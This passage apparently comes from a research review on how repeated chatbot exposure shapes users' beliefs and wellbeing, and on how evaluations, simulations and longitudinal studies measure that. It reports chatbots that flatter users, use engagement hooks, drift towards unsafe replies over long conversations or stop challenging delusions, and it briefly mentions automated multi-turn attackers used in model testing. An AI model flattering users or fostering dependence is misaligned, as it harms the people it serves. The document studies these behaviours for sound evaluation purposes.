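new total = (*r* + *g*) × old total + *u*

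With feedback *g*, the ceiling becomes *u*/(1 − *r* − *g*), where *u* is the unit effect and *r* is weekly retention. If *u* is 0.01 SD, *r* is 90% and there is no feedback, the total levels off at 0.10 SD. A *g* of 5% doubles the ceiling to 0.20 SD, and a *g* of 10% removes it. Feedback can therefore raise the total much more when effects last than when they fade quickly. With retention of 50%, a *g* of 5% raises the ceiling only from 0.020 to 0.022 SD. Feedback can also be negative, since a user who grows bored or irritated may use the chatbot less.

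Maintenance occurs when exposure keeps a belief from changing. A father who thinks nursing is for women might gradually have changed his mind if a slanted assistant hadn't kept confirming his view. His answers in January and December would be identical, so only a comparison with similar people who used a neutral assistant could reveal the effect.

The chatbot trials provide evidence for parts of a loop in which exposure can increase the wish for more exposure. Using a warm chatbot for a month made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. People who were sadder about the end of their conversations also expressed this wish more strongly, but someone prone to attachment would score high on both questions anyway. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A preference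 formed after briefly trying each chatbot could start a loop, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier flattery increased the preference.

No trial has followed the whole loop, in which an effect on the user leads to more use and then to a larger effect. Research on older media offers limited help. In *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement*, people who chose which of two television commentaries on COVID-19 to watch moved further towards the view they already favoured. Because they chose for themselves, they may have been moving that way already. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on political polarisation and the recommender systems that select posts and videos for people, found that the most direct evidence concerned what these systems show people. The evidence that users and systems reinforce each other was inconsistent and indirect.

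A chatbot could also adapt to its user, which would increase the dose as well as the number of exposures. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this might tighten the feedback loop compared with social media, because a chatbot can write a new argument to answer the user's last objection, while a feed mainly chooses among existing posts. Giving chatbots a memory had little effect on closeness in the five-day trial and none on appeal or well-being in the four-week trial. But that memory stored facts about the user, and the researchers didn't set the chatbots to learn which arguments each person accepted.

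To study a loop in ordinary use, researchers have to separate changes within a person from differences between people. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who often used several media at once had more attention problems than others. But when an individual's media multitasking rose above its usual level, that person's attention problems did not increase afterwards, nor did a rise in attention problems lead to more multitasking. Similarly, a survey might find that heavy users of an assistant hold stronger stereotypes even though no user's stereotypes changed. Thomas and colleagues show that some common statistical models combine the two kinds of difference and can produce evidence of a spiral where there is none.

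### Who is affected more

Loops can also run faster in some people than in others. Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, argue that media may affect some people strongly even when the average effect is small. They group the causes of these differences into disposition (such as temperament, existing beliefs and mood), stage of development, and social surroundings.

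The same characteristic can lead someone to use a medium and also make the medium affect that person more. A lonely person, for example, may talk to a warm chatbot more often and also be more moved by each conversation. Multiplying average use by the average effect would then underestimate the change for the whole population, as well as for lonely people. Suppose half of users have 10 conversations a week with an effect of 0.01 SD each, and the other half have 2 conversations a week with no effect. If the effects don't fade, the average change is 0.05 SD a week, but multiplying the averages (6 conversations and 0.005 SD) gives 0.03 SD.

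In the year before the four-week trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support, but only 4% did so daily, which suggests that exposure is uneven. A trial that gives everyone one conversation a day measures the effect of a fixed exposure, but it doesn't reproduce the connection between who uses a chatbot and how it affects them.

Valkenburg and Peter would expect a stereotyped slant to have more effect on people who already lean the same way, because familiar ideas are easier to take in, and on people whose families agree with it. The opposite is also plausible, since someone who already thinks nearly all nurses are women can't raise that estimate much. As with mainstreaming and resonance, researchers would need to make their predictions in advance.

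There is little direct evidence from the chatbot trials that some people are more susceptible than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects on their main outcomes did not depend on how strong people's social networks were, how agreeable they were or how much they already trusted AI advice. But with about 340 people per group, the trial could only detect large differences in effect between different kinds of people. If flattery had an effect of 0.35 SD on half of the participants and 0.05 SD on the other half, a trial of that size would miss the difference about half the time.

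Kirk and colleagues classified individuals by how their own answers changed. Over the month, 23% came to like the chatbot less but feel sadder when each week's conversations ended, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional matters with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one. The classification depends only on whether each score went up or down, so it includes people whose answers barely changed, and it isn't a diagnosis. But it identifies a pattern that averages would hide, because 45% of participants came to both like the chatbot more and miss it more.

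Li and colleagues cite research in which social media use was associated with better moods for some adolescents, worse moods for others and little difference for the rest. All three chatbot trials recruited only adults, although Valkenburg and Peter expect a person's stage of development to matter most in childhood and early adulthood.

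## What tests of single answers miss

Trials that follow people take weeks, and companies release new models every few months, so most evaluations examine only the model. In a single-answer test, a person or another language model checks each reply against a written rule. In the simplest version, each reply passes or fails, and the model's score is the share that pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such score, the safe completion rate, which is the share of replies that comply with the company's safety policies.

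Testing answers one at a time works well for a reply that explains how to build a weapon, because one such reply is already a failure. The cumulative-exposure model concerns harm that builds up over many replies, each of which would pass such a test.

### A lean below the pass mark

Suppose an assistant writes short stories about members of a profession in which half the workers are women, but makes 52% of the characters men. No single story breaks a rule, so 10,000 of them could all pass a test that grades each story pass or fail.

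Counting the characters would reveal the tilt, but it takes a lot of stories. Even an assistant with no slant will rarely produce exactly 50% men. Over *n* stories, chance makes the share vary with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. By the usual standard (5% significance), the tilt counts as real only if the share is at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true share has to lie another 0.84 beyond it, or 2.8 in total. The tilt is 0.02, so

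0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5/√*n*

which gives √*n* = 70 and *n* = 4,900. An evaluator who collected only 100 stories would miss the tilt more than nine times in ten. A tilt of 51 to 49 would take about 19,600 stories, because halving the tilt quadruples the number.

But a slant this hard to detect also exposes readers to very little bias. Someone who read one of these stories every day would encounter about seven extra men in a year. Unless each one has a surprisingly large effect, evaluators can reasonably look for stronger slants first.

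### Rare failures that recur

A model that fails once in 1,000 replies has a pass rate of 99.9%, but someone who sends it ten messages a day will still get about four failures a year. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing these failures entirely.

When a test finds no failures in *n* prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A perfect score on 500 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, or about 22 failures a year for a user who sends ten prompts a day.

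Strictly speaking, these failures fall outside the cumulative-exposure model, because each is unacceptable by itself. At four a year, they are also too far apart for their effects to build up much. Even if each effect had a half-life of 3.6 months, the total would level off at about twice the effect of one failure.

Some users can get many more failures than the average user. If failures occur mainly when people talk about loneliness, an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 answers could be 1 in 10 for someone who talks about it every night.

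### What companies' published rates measure

Error rates on hard tests are easy to confuse with error rates in average use. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI built its hardest tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average use. Those rates are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how many failures a user should expect.

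OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each from five political angles. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, such as giving one side more coverage or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. The worst scores for two older models were 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

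OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias. At that rate, the average user, who sends about 1,300 messages a year, would see at most one biased reply every eight years.

However, that total includes replies about cooking and code. If politics makes up half a percent of replies, as it did of American conversations with Claude, up to 2% of political replies could be biased. This estimate is rough because the two companies have different users and a conversation usually contains several replies.

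The method also has a pass mark, and the grader sees one reply at a time, so a slight lean may not count as a sign of bias. The score measures how biased a reply is, regardless of direction. An assistant that always leaned slightly left could therefore get the same score as one that leaned left and right equally often, although only the first would push a user steadily one way.

The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, however, found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Both findings can be true, because people who judge political answers aren't judging the other 99.5%. Their perceptions also depend on their own politics, so they are no more neutral a benchmark than a company's grader.

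### Assistants that remember their users

Most tests use a model with no memory of the user, but many people use assistants that store details about them. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured the difference. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then sent the same prompts repeatedly to the underlying models without memory.

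Real users' assistants gave more varied answers than the memoryless models to all nine questions that asked for recommendations. When asked for companies, for example, the memoryless models recommended Tesla 93% of the time, and the users' assistants 35%. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because a chat app can differ from the bare model in other ways, such as its built-in instructions.

In this case the standard test exaggerated the slant. A shared lean towards Tesla was much weaker in real use, and a lean towards male engineers might be too.

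But the 35% is an average over users. Every user's assistant might recommend Tesla about a third of the time, or about a third of users might get Tesla every time and the rest never. The cumulative-exposure model predicts a much larger effect on some people in the second case. To find out which is true, researchers would have to repeat the question many times from each account.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute for real accounts, which they call sock puppets. Before asking each question, they gave the model either a description of an invented user or someone else's earlier conversations. Recommendations varied even more with the descriptions than they did in real accounts. Simulated personalisation can therefore exaggerate this variation, and the researchers recommend calibrating simulations against data from real users.

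### Auditing the whole distribution of answers

An evaluator can find a lean too small to make any single answer fail by scoring the answers together instead of one at a time. They choose a benchmark, send many differently worded prompts, count a feature of the replies, and report how far the total differs from the benchmark. Van der Linden and colleagues audited their fictional worker profiles this way.

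The slants in the running example are much easier to detect than a tilt of 52 to 48. The table shows how many answers an audit needs, again with 5% significance and 80% power.

| Slant | Benchmark | Assistant | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight tilt towards men | 50% | 52% | 4,900 |
| Moderate tilt towards men | 50% | 55% | 780 |
| Too few female engineers | 21.8% | 10% | 80 |
| Too many female nurses | 87.3% | 95% | 120 |

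So about 200 stories would be enough to show that the assistant underrepresents male nurses and female engineers, even if a reviewer would accept each story. This narrows the case against single-answer tests, because testers can detect a slant with prompts sent one at a time if they count the results.

People disagree about which benchmark an audit should use, since some would prefer equal numbers of men and women to the workforce figures. A slant in tone may have no benchmark at all, because no statistic can establish how often an assistant ought to agree with its user. An auditor who checks 200 possible slants at 5% significance should also expect about ten false alarms if none of the slants is real.

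An audit measures the dose but not the delivered exposure, unless the auditors draw their prompts from logs of real conversations.

### Following the conversation past the first reply

Some behaviour appears only later in a conversation, so researchers have built longer tests. Many of these study misuse, in which the user works towards a harmful answer over several messages. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that changed their strategy after each reply, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Such tests can miss harm from cumulative exposure, in which the user isn't seeking a harmful answer. For example, a model that resists every attacker could still flatter its ordinary users.

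*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary users. It starts with a code of conduct for chatbots, which the researchers wrote with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Under the code, for example, a chatbot should not offer unsolicited praise, present itself as a replacement for human company, or use "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation for no reason. An informed adult can override most of these rules by asking for role-play.

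The researchers then searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that led a chatbot to break the code. They also rewrote some near misses. The resulting benchmark has 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, each pairing a message with a rule that a model might break. Of 26 models, Grok 4.7 broke the rule least often, in 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. The lowest rate five months earlier was 27.2%.

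These results come from single replies, so a single-answer test can catch fairly mild behaviour if its rules are strict enough. The rates don't measure how often models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages on which at least one model had already failed.

Strict rules also give graders more room to disagree. In the same set of replies, one grading model flagged 49% for engagement hooks and another flagged 79%. The graders agreed much more closely on flattery and claims to have feelings.

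Huang and colleagues continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges after the first reply, with a small language model playing the user and three older chatbots replying. When a chatbot's first reply had followed a rule, the chatbot broke that rule within the next three replies 45.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the first reply had already broken it.

The 45.9% figure shows that a clean first reply is weak evidence about the rest of a conversation. It doesn't show that chatbots get steadily worse, because three more replies also provide three more chances to fail. In these cases, 25.6% of the second replies broke the rule. If all three replies had independently had that chance of failing, 59% of cases would have contained at least one failure, which is more than the researchers found. The rise in the failure rate to 31.5% by the fourth reply is better evidence of decline, but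 it is a fairly small increase.

The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one was not. Each model wrote its own reply at every turn, but the earlier replies it saw were always ChatGPT's. Grok 4.7 again did best, failing 20.1% of checks.

Rankings on the two tests were similar overall (a correlation of 0.73). One exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from sixth place to 14th. Its failure rate rose from 30.8% to 64.7%, mainly because it flattered users more and imitated casual human speech more. A company that tested only opening replies would have missed this increase.

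### A month with a simulated user

Five turns are still far fewer than a month of use. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated 30 days of conversation between AI companions and users aged 3 to 29. Their system, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), has three parts:

- Theater writes each day's scene and stores memories of earlier days.
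- Stage plays the user. It keeps a set of numbers for the user's psychological state, such as separation anxiety, and updates them every evening.
- Judge reads the conversations and scores the companion's safety from 0 to 4.

The researchers tested six models on 24 kinds of risk at three levels of psychological vulnerability, in 432 trials covering 12,960 simulated days. On 100 sample conversations, the judge's scores agreed well with those of three human experts (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

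Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, and that estimates become stable only after about 20 days, or 140 exchanges. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far is at least as high as its score on the first day. By day 30, this share averaged 47% and ranged from 37.5% to 55.6% across models.

Chance could explain most of this result. The share has to start at 100%, because the average on the first day equals the first score. If a companion's behaviour never changes and its daily scores vary only by chance, its first score will be better than its long-run average about half the time, so the share will fall to around 50% without any decline in safety. A companion that scores a perfect 4 on the first day falls permanently below its baseline as soon as it scores any lower. The curve would also flatten once the averages had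 settled, whether or not the risk had stopped growing. A drop in the average daily score would be clearer evidence that companions become less safe.

The measure closest to the running example is how well a companion counters the stereotypes of users aged 19 to 29. On this measure, only 6 of 18 trials ended at or above the first day's score. If each trial had an even chance of doing so, a result that low would occur about one time in eight.

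Comparisons between age groups are also uncertain because the researchers used different language models to play different groups. They found that safety in conversations with adolescents took longest to assess, but adolescents were the only group played by Llama 4 Maverick.

TSJ handles acceptable replies in a more original way. When a conversation goes badly wrong, the judge looks back for earlier replies that may have led to it and takes a point off each. A reply that seemed fine on day 2 can lose a point because of what happened on day 5. This is close to what the cumulative-exposure model needs, but the judge is making an educated guess about which replies contributed. The researchers could test whether an earlier reply mattered by rerunning the simulation many times with that reply changed.

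Making a simulated person behave consistently for months is itself a research problem. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks a simulated user's changing goals and surroundings. In one 60-day run, its simulated users repeated themselves less than those of four simpler systems.

### Bias that builds up in an assistant's memory

An assistant's own slant can also grow if stored conversations influence its later answers. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models one of three memory systems and had a simulated user ask each model 100 questions. In some runs, up to 30% of the questions contained a prejudice as background. For instance, the user might blame a setback at work on a particular group before asking an ordinary exam question.

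Every 20 questions, the researchers audited the assistant by asking it to make decisions about people who differed only in the group they belonged to. For example, they asked it to predict the salaries of equally qualified men and women on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which is zero if the assistant treats every group alike.

DeepSeek V3.1's bias rose by 5.65 points over 80 questions at the highest level of prejudice when it used the memory system Mem0. The increase was 1.72 points with another memory system, so how an assistant stores and retrieves information matters a great deal. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did too, perhaps because it is worse at picking up on context.

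Prejudice about one group often affected decisions about others. When a single kind of bias was introduced, 70% of the other kinds measured increased, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When a second model labeled biased memories before the assistant used them, DeepSeek's increase fell to 2.55 points.

A test without memory would have shown only the starting level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's test score may not describe an assistant someone has used for months. But the prejudice came from the user, who expressed it far more often than most people would. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, found that models became more biased over a conversation, but their tests also planted cues in the user's messages. Neither result shows that an assistant would develop a slant about nurses by itself.

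If someone is already prejudiced, an assistant with memory could create a feedback loop by repeating the person's assumptions back to them. Ma and colleagues' experiment tested only half of this loop, because the simulated user's questions didn't depend on the assistant's answers.

### The case for scoring whole dialogues

Supporters of interactive evaluation, which studies exchanges between a user and a model over many turns, have three main objections to standard tests. The tests don't measure changes over time. They don't account for differences between users, although a chatbot may respond differently to a child, an expert and someone in distress. They also measure what a model writes, while many of the harms in question are changes in what people think and do.

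The last objection is the most serious, because making tests longer doesn't resolve it. A reply can contain manipulative language without manipulating anyone. Supporters therefore want evaluators to specify how they expect a behaviour to affect people, and then measure that effect.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, makes a similar argument about psychiatric harm. Clinicians have described a minority of chatbot users who drifted over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others slept badly, used the chatbot compulsively or withdrew from people, sometimes without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. These are individual cases, and Morrin wants clinicians to collect them systematically so that researchers can work out how common they are.

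Morrin points out that medical school examiners judge a trainee doctor by watching a whole interview with an actor, not by one scripted line. Likewise, evaluators should score the entire dialogue and report when a warning sign first appears, whether the chatbot challenges a false belief, and whether it keeps offering help. They could use methods from psychotherapy researchers, who track small changes in certainty or mood from turn to turn.

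Some evaluators have begun to test longer conversations. Psychosis-bench, a benchmark for delusions, uses 12-turn scenarios, and OpenAI has published results from 40-turn conversations about self-harm. In OpenAI's tests, replies from an August 2025 version of GPT-5 got worse as conversations grew longer, while those from an October version stayed more stable. Because harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges, Morrin also wants researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations.

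Scoring whole dialogues would catch a chatbot that gradually stops challenging a delusion. It would be less useful for the running example, because a user might read only one answer about a nurse or an engineer in a month. An evaluation of that case would need to cover a year of sessions, most of them about something else.

### What a simulated user cannot show

The change in a person depends on the dose, the delivered exposure, the unit effect and retention. Tests of a model can measure the dose, and records of real conversations can show the delivered exposure. A simulated user will also produce numbers for the unit effect and retention, but those numbers are the simulator's output, not measurements of people.

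In TSJ, for example, a language model decides each evening how much the simulated child's feelings have changed, up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated child could therefore go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days. A real child might take five months, or never become anxious. Experts checked TSJ's judge by comparing its ratings of the companion's replies with their own, which doesn't test whether real children would change as the simulated ones did.

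A simulation of the running example would have the same problem. A language model playing the father might use a slanted assistant for a simulated year and end up advising his daughter against engineering. But language models are good at continuing patterns in the text they have read, and Ma and colleagues found that some do this much more than others, so the size of the effect could depend on which model played the father.

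Morrin warns that clinicians can't reliably read a person's mental state even from the text of real conversations, because two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. Morrin therefore recommends asking users directly how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how they slept.

Simulations are still useful for finding out how a model responds in situations that researchers shouldn't create for real people, such as giving a vulnerable four-year-old a possibly harmful AI companion for a month. If a simulation shows that the companion tells children it is hungry and will starve, the company can fix that without knowing how many children would have believed it.

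For milder behaviour, evaluators need to know the size of the effect, which they can only measure by studying people. Once a trial has measured how a behaviour affects people, evaluators can use cheap tests to count how often a new model does it. The count is a good guide to the effect only at doses close to those in the trial. In the four-week experiment on warmth, for example, people did not become most attached to the warmest chatbot.

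## Studies that follow people over time

Studies of how an assistant changes people differ mainly in who decides each person's exposure. Mitchell and colleagues compare controlled trials, field studies, and simulations of users. Trials can isolate a cause, but they usually last only a few weeks, and people may behave differently when they know researchers will read their conversations. Field studies capture ordinary behaviour on a large scale but can't establish causes. Simulated users can be studied without exposing anyone to harm, but they have no beliefs to change.

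The table leaves out simulations and divides trials and field studies further. In a trial, researchers can change an assistant or take it away. In a field study, they can question people or read their conversations.

| Design | Who decides the exposure | What it measures best | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to different models | Researchers, by chance | The effect of one slant | Short, and participants know they are in a study |
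| Random withdrawal of AI | Researchers, by chance | The effect of AI as a whole on people who already use it | Doesn't show which feature is responsible |
| Panel survey | Users | Changes in ordinary life over a year or more | Heavy users differ from light users in other ways |
| Usage logs | Users | Dose and delivered exposure | No direct measure of beliefs |

### Why assignment matters

One trial produced both kinds of evidence, and they supported different conclusions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic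 use.

The updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. A survey of the same people would have produced only the second result, and readers might have concluded that chatbots make people lonely.

Li and colleagues point out that Fang and colleagues did not randomise the amount of use, so the second result doesn't show that extra use caused the harm. Someone whose partner was away that month might have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more.

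Despite its null result, the trial could easily have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each mode. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or a slightly smaller one after adjusting for earlier answers. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

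Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a control group that played word games instead of using a chatbot. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. But with 183 participants, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

### Taking AI away from people who use it

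As more people use AI, researchers will find it harder to recruit anyone who doesn't. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

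The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would have similar expectations. People who know they are giving something up for a study may report the benefits they think the researchers want.

During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The p-values (0.028 and 0.016) imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30, so the results don't show that the benefit grew. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, which could explain why they remained less lonely. However, the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in AI use.

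The evidence of growth is better for how often people socialised. The 14-day group reported more social interactions each day than the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks (p = 0.004). The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which is consistent with the effects of AI building up over years. But the fall did not depend on how much time people spent using AI each day, which is evidence against a simple relationship between exposure and effect. Neither comparison was randomised, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

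The trial also can't show which feature of AI caused the effect. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead of a chatbot. Turning to other people would reduce loneliness even if all the chatbot's answers had been balanced.

A withdrawal trial could still test whether a slant has changed people's beliefs, but only if the change fades quickly. Suppose years of use have strengthened someone's stereotypes by 0.10 SD. Two weeks without AI would remove 0.075 SD if the effect has a half-life of one week, but less than 0.01 SD if the half-life is 3.6 months. A trial that found no change after two weeks could therefore mean that the assistant had never affected people's beliefs, or that its effect lasts.

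### What panel surveys can separate

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people several times. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others and had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the first survey.

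Chatbot use in the first year predicted lower well-being in the second only through chatbot use in the second. The conclusion therefore depends on a link between second-year use and second-year well-being, which people reported in the same survey. Falling well-being could have led them to use chatbots more, and two surveys a year apart can't show which came first.

By surveying the same people more than once, researchers can try to establish whether heavier use of an assistant or stronger stereotypes came first. They have traditionally used the cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether people who use an assistant more in January hold stronger stereotypes in December than others who gave the same answers about stereotypes in January. It also tests whether people with stronger stereotypes in January use the assistant more in December than others who used it equally in January.

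This method can find an effect where there is none. Suppose upbringing influences both how much people use an assistant and how strongly they hold a stereotype, but neither affects the other. The correlation between use and the stereotype is 0.2, both within a survey and from one survey to the next. People's answers about the stereotype have a correlation of 0.5 between surveys. The model then estimates the effect of use as

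(0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.10

although the true effect is zero. A single answer is an imperfect measure of a lasting belief, so controlling for it removes only part of the influence of upbringing. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations with realistic assumptions in which the model was very likely to find false effects and sometimes underestimated real ones.

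*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) proposed an alternative model that estimates each person's usual level of assistant use and stereotyped belief. The model then tests whether someone who uses an assistant more than they usually do later holds stronger stereotypes than usual. Upbringing can't explain such a change, because a person's upbringing is the same in every survey.

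But other causes do change. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of a party, which makes people more talkative and happier on the same day even if talking has no effect on happiness. Similarly, a man who is about to become a father might ask an assistant for more advice and also become more traditional. Researchers using the model would wrongly attribute his change in views to the assistant unless they had measured the pregnancy.

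The model can also hide the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose someone has used a slanted assistant at a steady rate for three years and holds stronger stereotypes as a result. If neither their use nor their beliefs change during the study, the model treats the accumulated effect as part of their usual level of stereotyping. Rohrer and Murayama warn that comparisons within people can miss effects that take longer to develop than the study lasts.

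The choice of measure can also affect the result. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier afterward. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found no significant effect of chatbot use. On both measures, people who felt lonelier or less connected went on to use chatbots more.

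Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, house moves and other events that could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use. That deals with some causes that change over time, but only the ones they asked about.

A randomised experiment with first-year students does not support the more worrying of their two results. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot was worse than a human stranger at reducing loneliness, but the researchers say the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. The chatbot seemed to ease negative mood.

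Panels also need to measure the outcome at the start. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 people a year after a five-week experiment. Those who had been more motivated to use AI, for example to escape their problems, reported more problematic use. But the researchers measured problematic use only in the last survey, so these people may already have been using AI problematically when the experiment began.

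### What usage logs add

Logs show how many nurses an assistant has described to someone and how many were men, which people don't remember.

Studies that follow people over time also record when each exposure happened. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may just be curious, but if they are spread over ten weekly sessions, the user may be at higher risk, even if the amount of text is the same. Timing also matters for slanted answers, because their effects fade between exposures.

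Conversation logs are poor evidence of what people believe. Someone who never mentions a stereotype to an assistant may still act on it elsewhere. Researchers have trained models to estimate traits and moods from text, but Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations that hold only in a particular context.

Most logs also belong to the companies that run the chatbots, although some users donate their conversations to researchers. A company could get much stronger evidence than outsiders can by giving a less slanted version of its model to a random group of users, then surveying both them and the other users. It would know what people saw in ordinary use and could fairly compare the two groups' beliefs.

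### Dropout and other sources of error

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants within a year. Most of the loss had nothing to do with chatbots, since 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But participants who had used chatbots intensively were less likely to return, and so were those with higher well-being.

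The researchers corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning and including it in their analysis. The estimate relied partly on how many tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted whether they returned but probably has little effect on well-being. The correction can't fully account for unmeasured reasons for not returning.

Random assignment doesn't solve the problem if more people leave one group than the other. In the withdrawal trial, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Money may explain the gap, because people earned $80 for giving up AI for 14 days and $5.71 for one day.

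A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the same kinds of people left both groups, apart from the extra 11.6% who left the control group. Had those people stayed, they would have made up 13.5% of the control group's finishers. Their absence would create a false difference of 0.10 SD only if their loneliness had fallen by 0.74 SD more than that of the people who remained. That seems unlikely, but a smaller gap could account for part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to adjust for dropout.

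The people who join a study may be unusual as well. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 1,250 met all the conditions, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend heavily on AI might have refused.

Awareness of being studied distorts the results less when both groups use an assistant, because everyone knows that researchers are watching. But participants who notice the slant may resist it or tell the researchers what they seem to want to hear. To check for this, researchers can ask participants at the end what they think the study was about, and see whether those who guessed correctly answered differently.

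Random assignment should also balance outside influences such as news and films across the two groups, but it can't stop participants from using other assistants. If people in the balanced group use a slanted chatbot at work, they still get some of the exposure, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their other AI use, and their results held up when they accounted for it.

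Models can change during a study too. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its chatbots over the year. In a trial, researchers can keep the same version throughout, though it may be out of date by the time they publish. The results remain useful if they report the dose and delivered exposure, because others can measure both for newer models and compare them.

### Exposing people to a suspected harm

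Researchers shouldn't give people a slant they know is harmful. A trial is easiest to justify when the harm is uncertain and people already encounter the slant in ordinary products. Researchers can then compare a typical assistant with a less slanted one, so nobody gets a more slanted assistant than they would have used anyway. A withdrawal trial also avoids adding to anyone's exposure.

A pilot can reveal risks that nobody had planned for. Akbulut and colleagues first tested their relationship-advice chatbot on 119 people for two days. It sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. Afterwards they explained the study to all participants, including those who had dropped out, and offered to delete their data.

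Consent is more difficult, because people who know a study is about gender stereotypes will look for them. Researchers can tell participants that versions of the assistant write differently and that the full purpose will be explained at the end. But explaining the slant afterwards may not undo its effect, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with their writing assistant. Researchers should therefore keep the dose low, exclude children and keep following participants after the exposure ends.

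### How many people a trial needs

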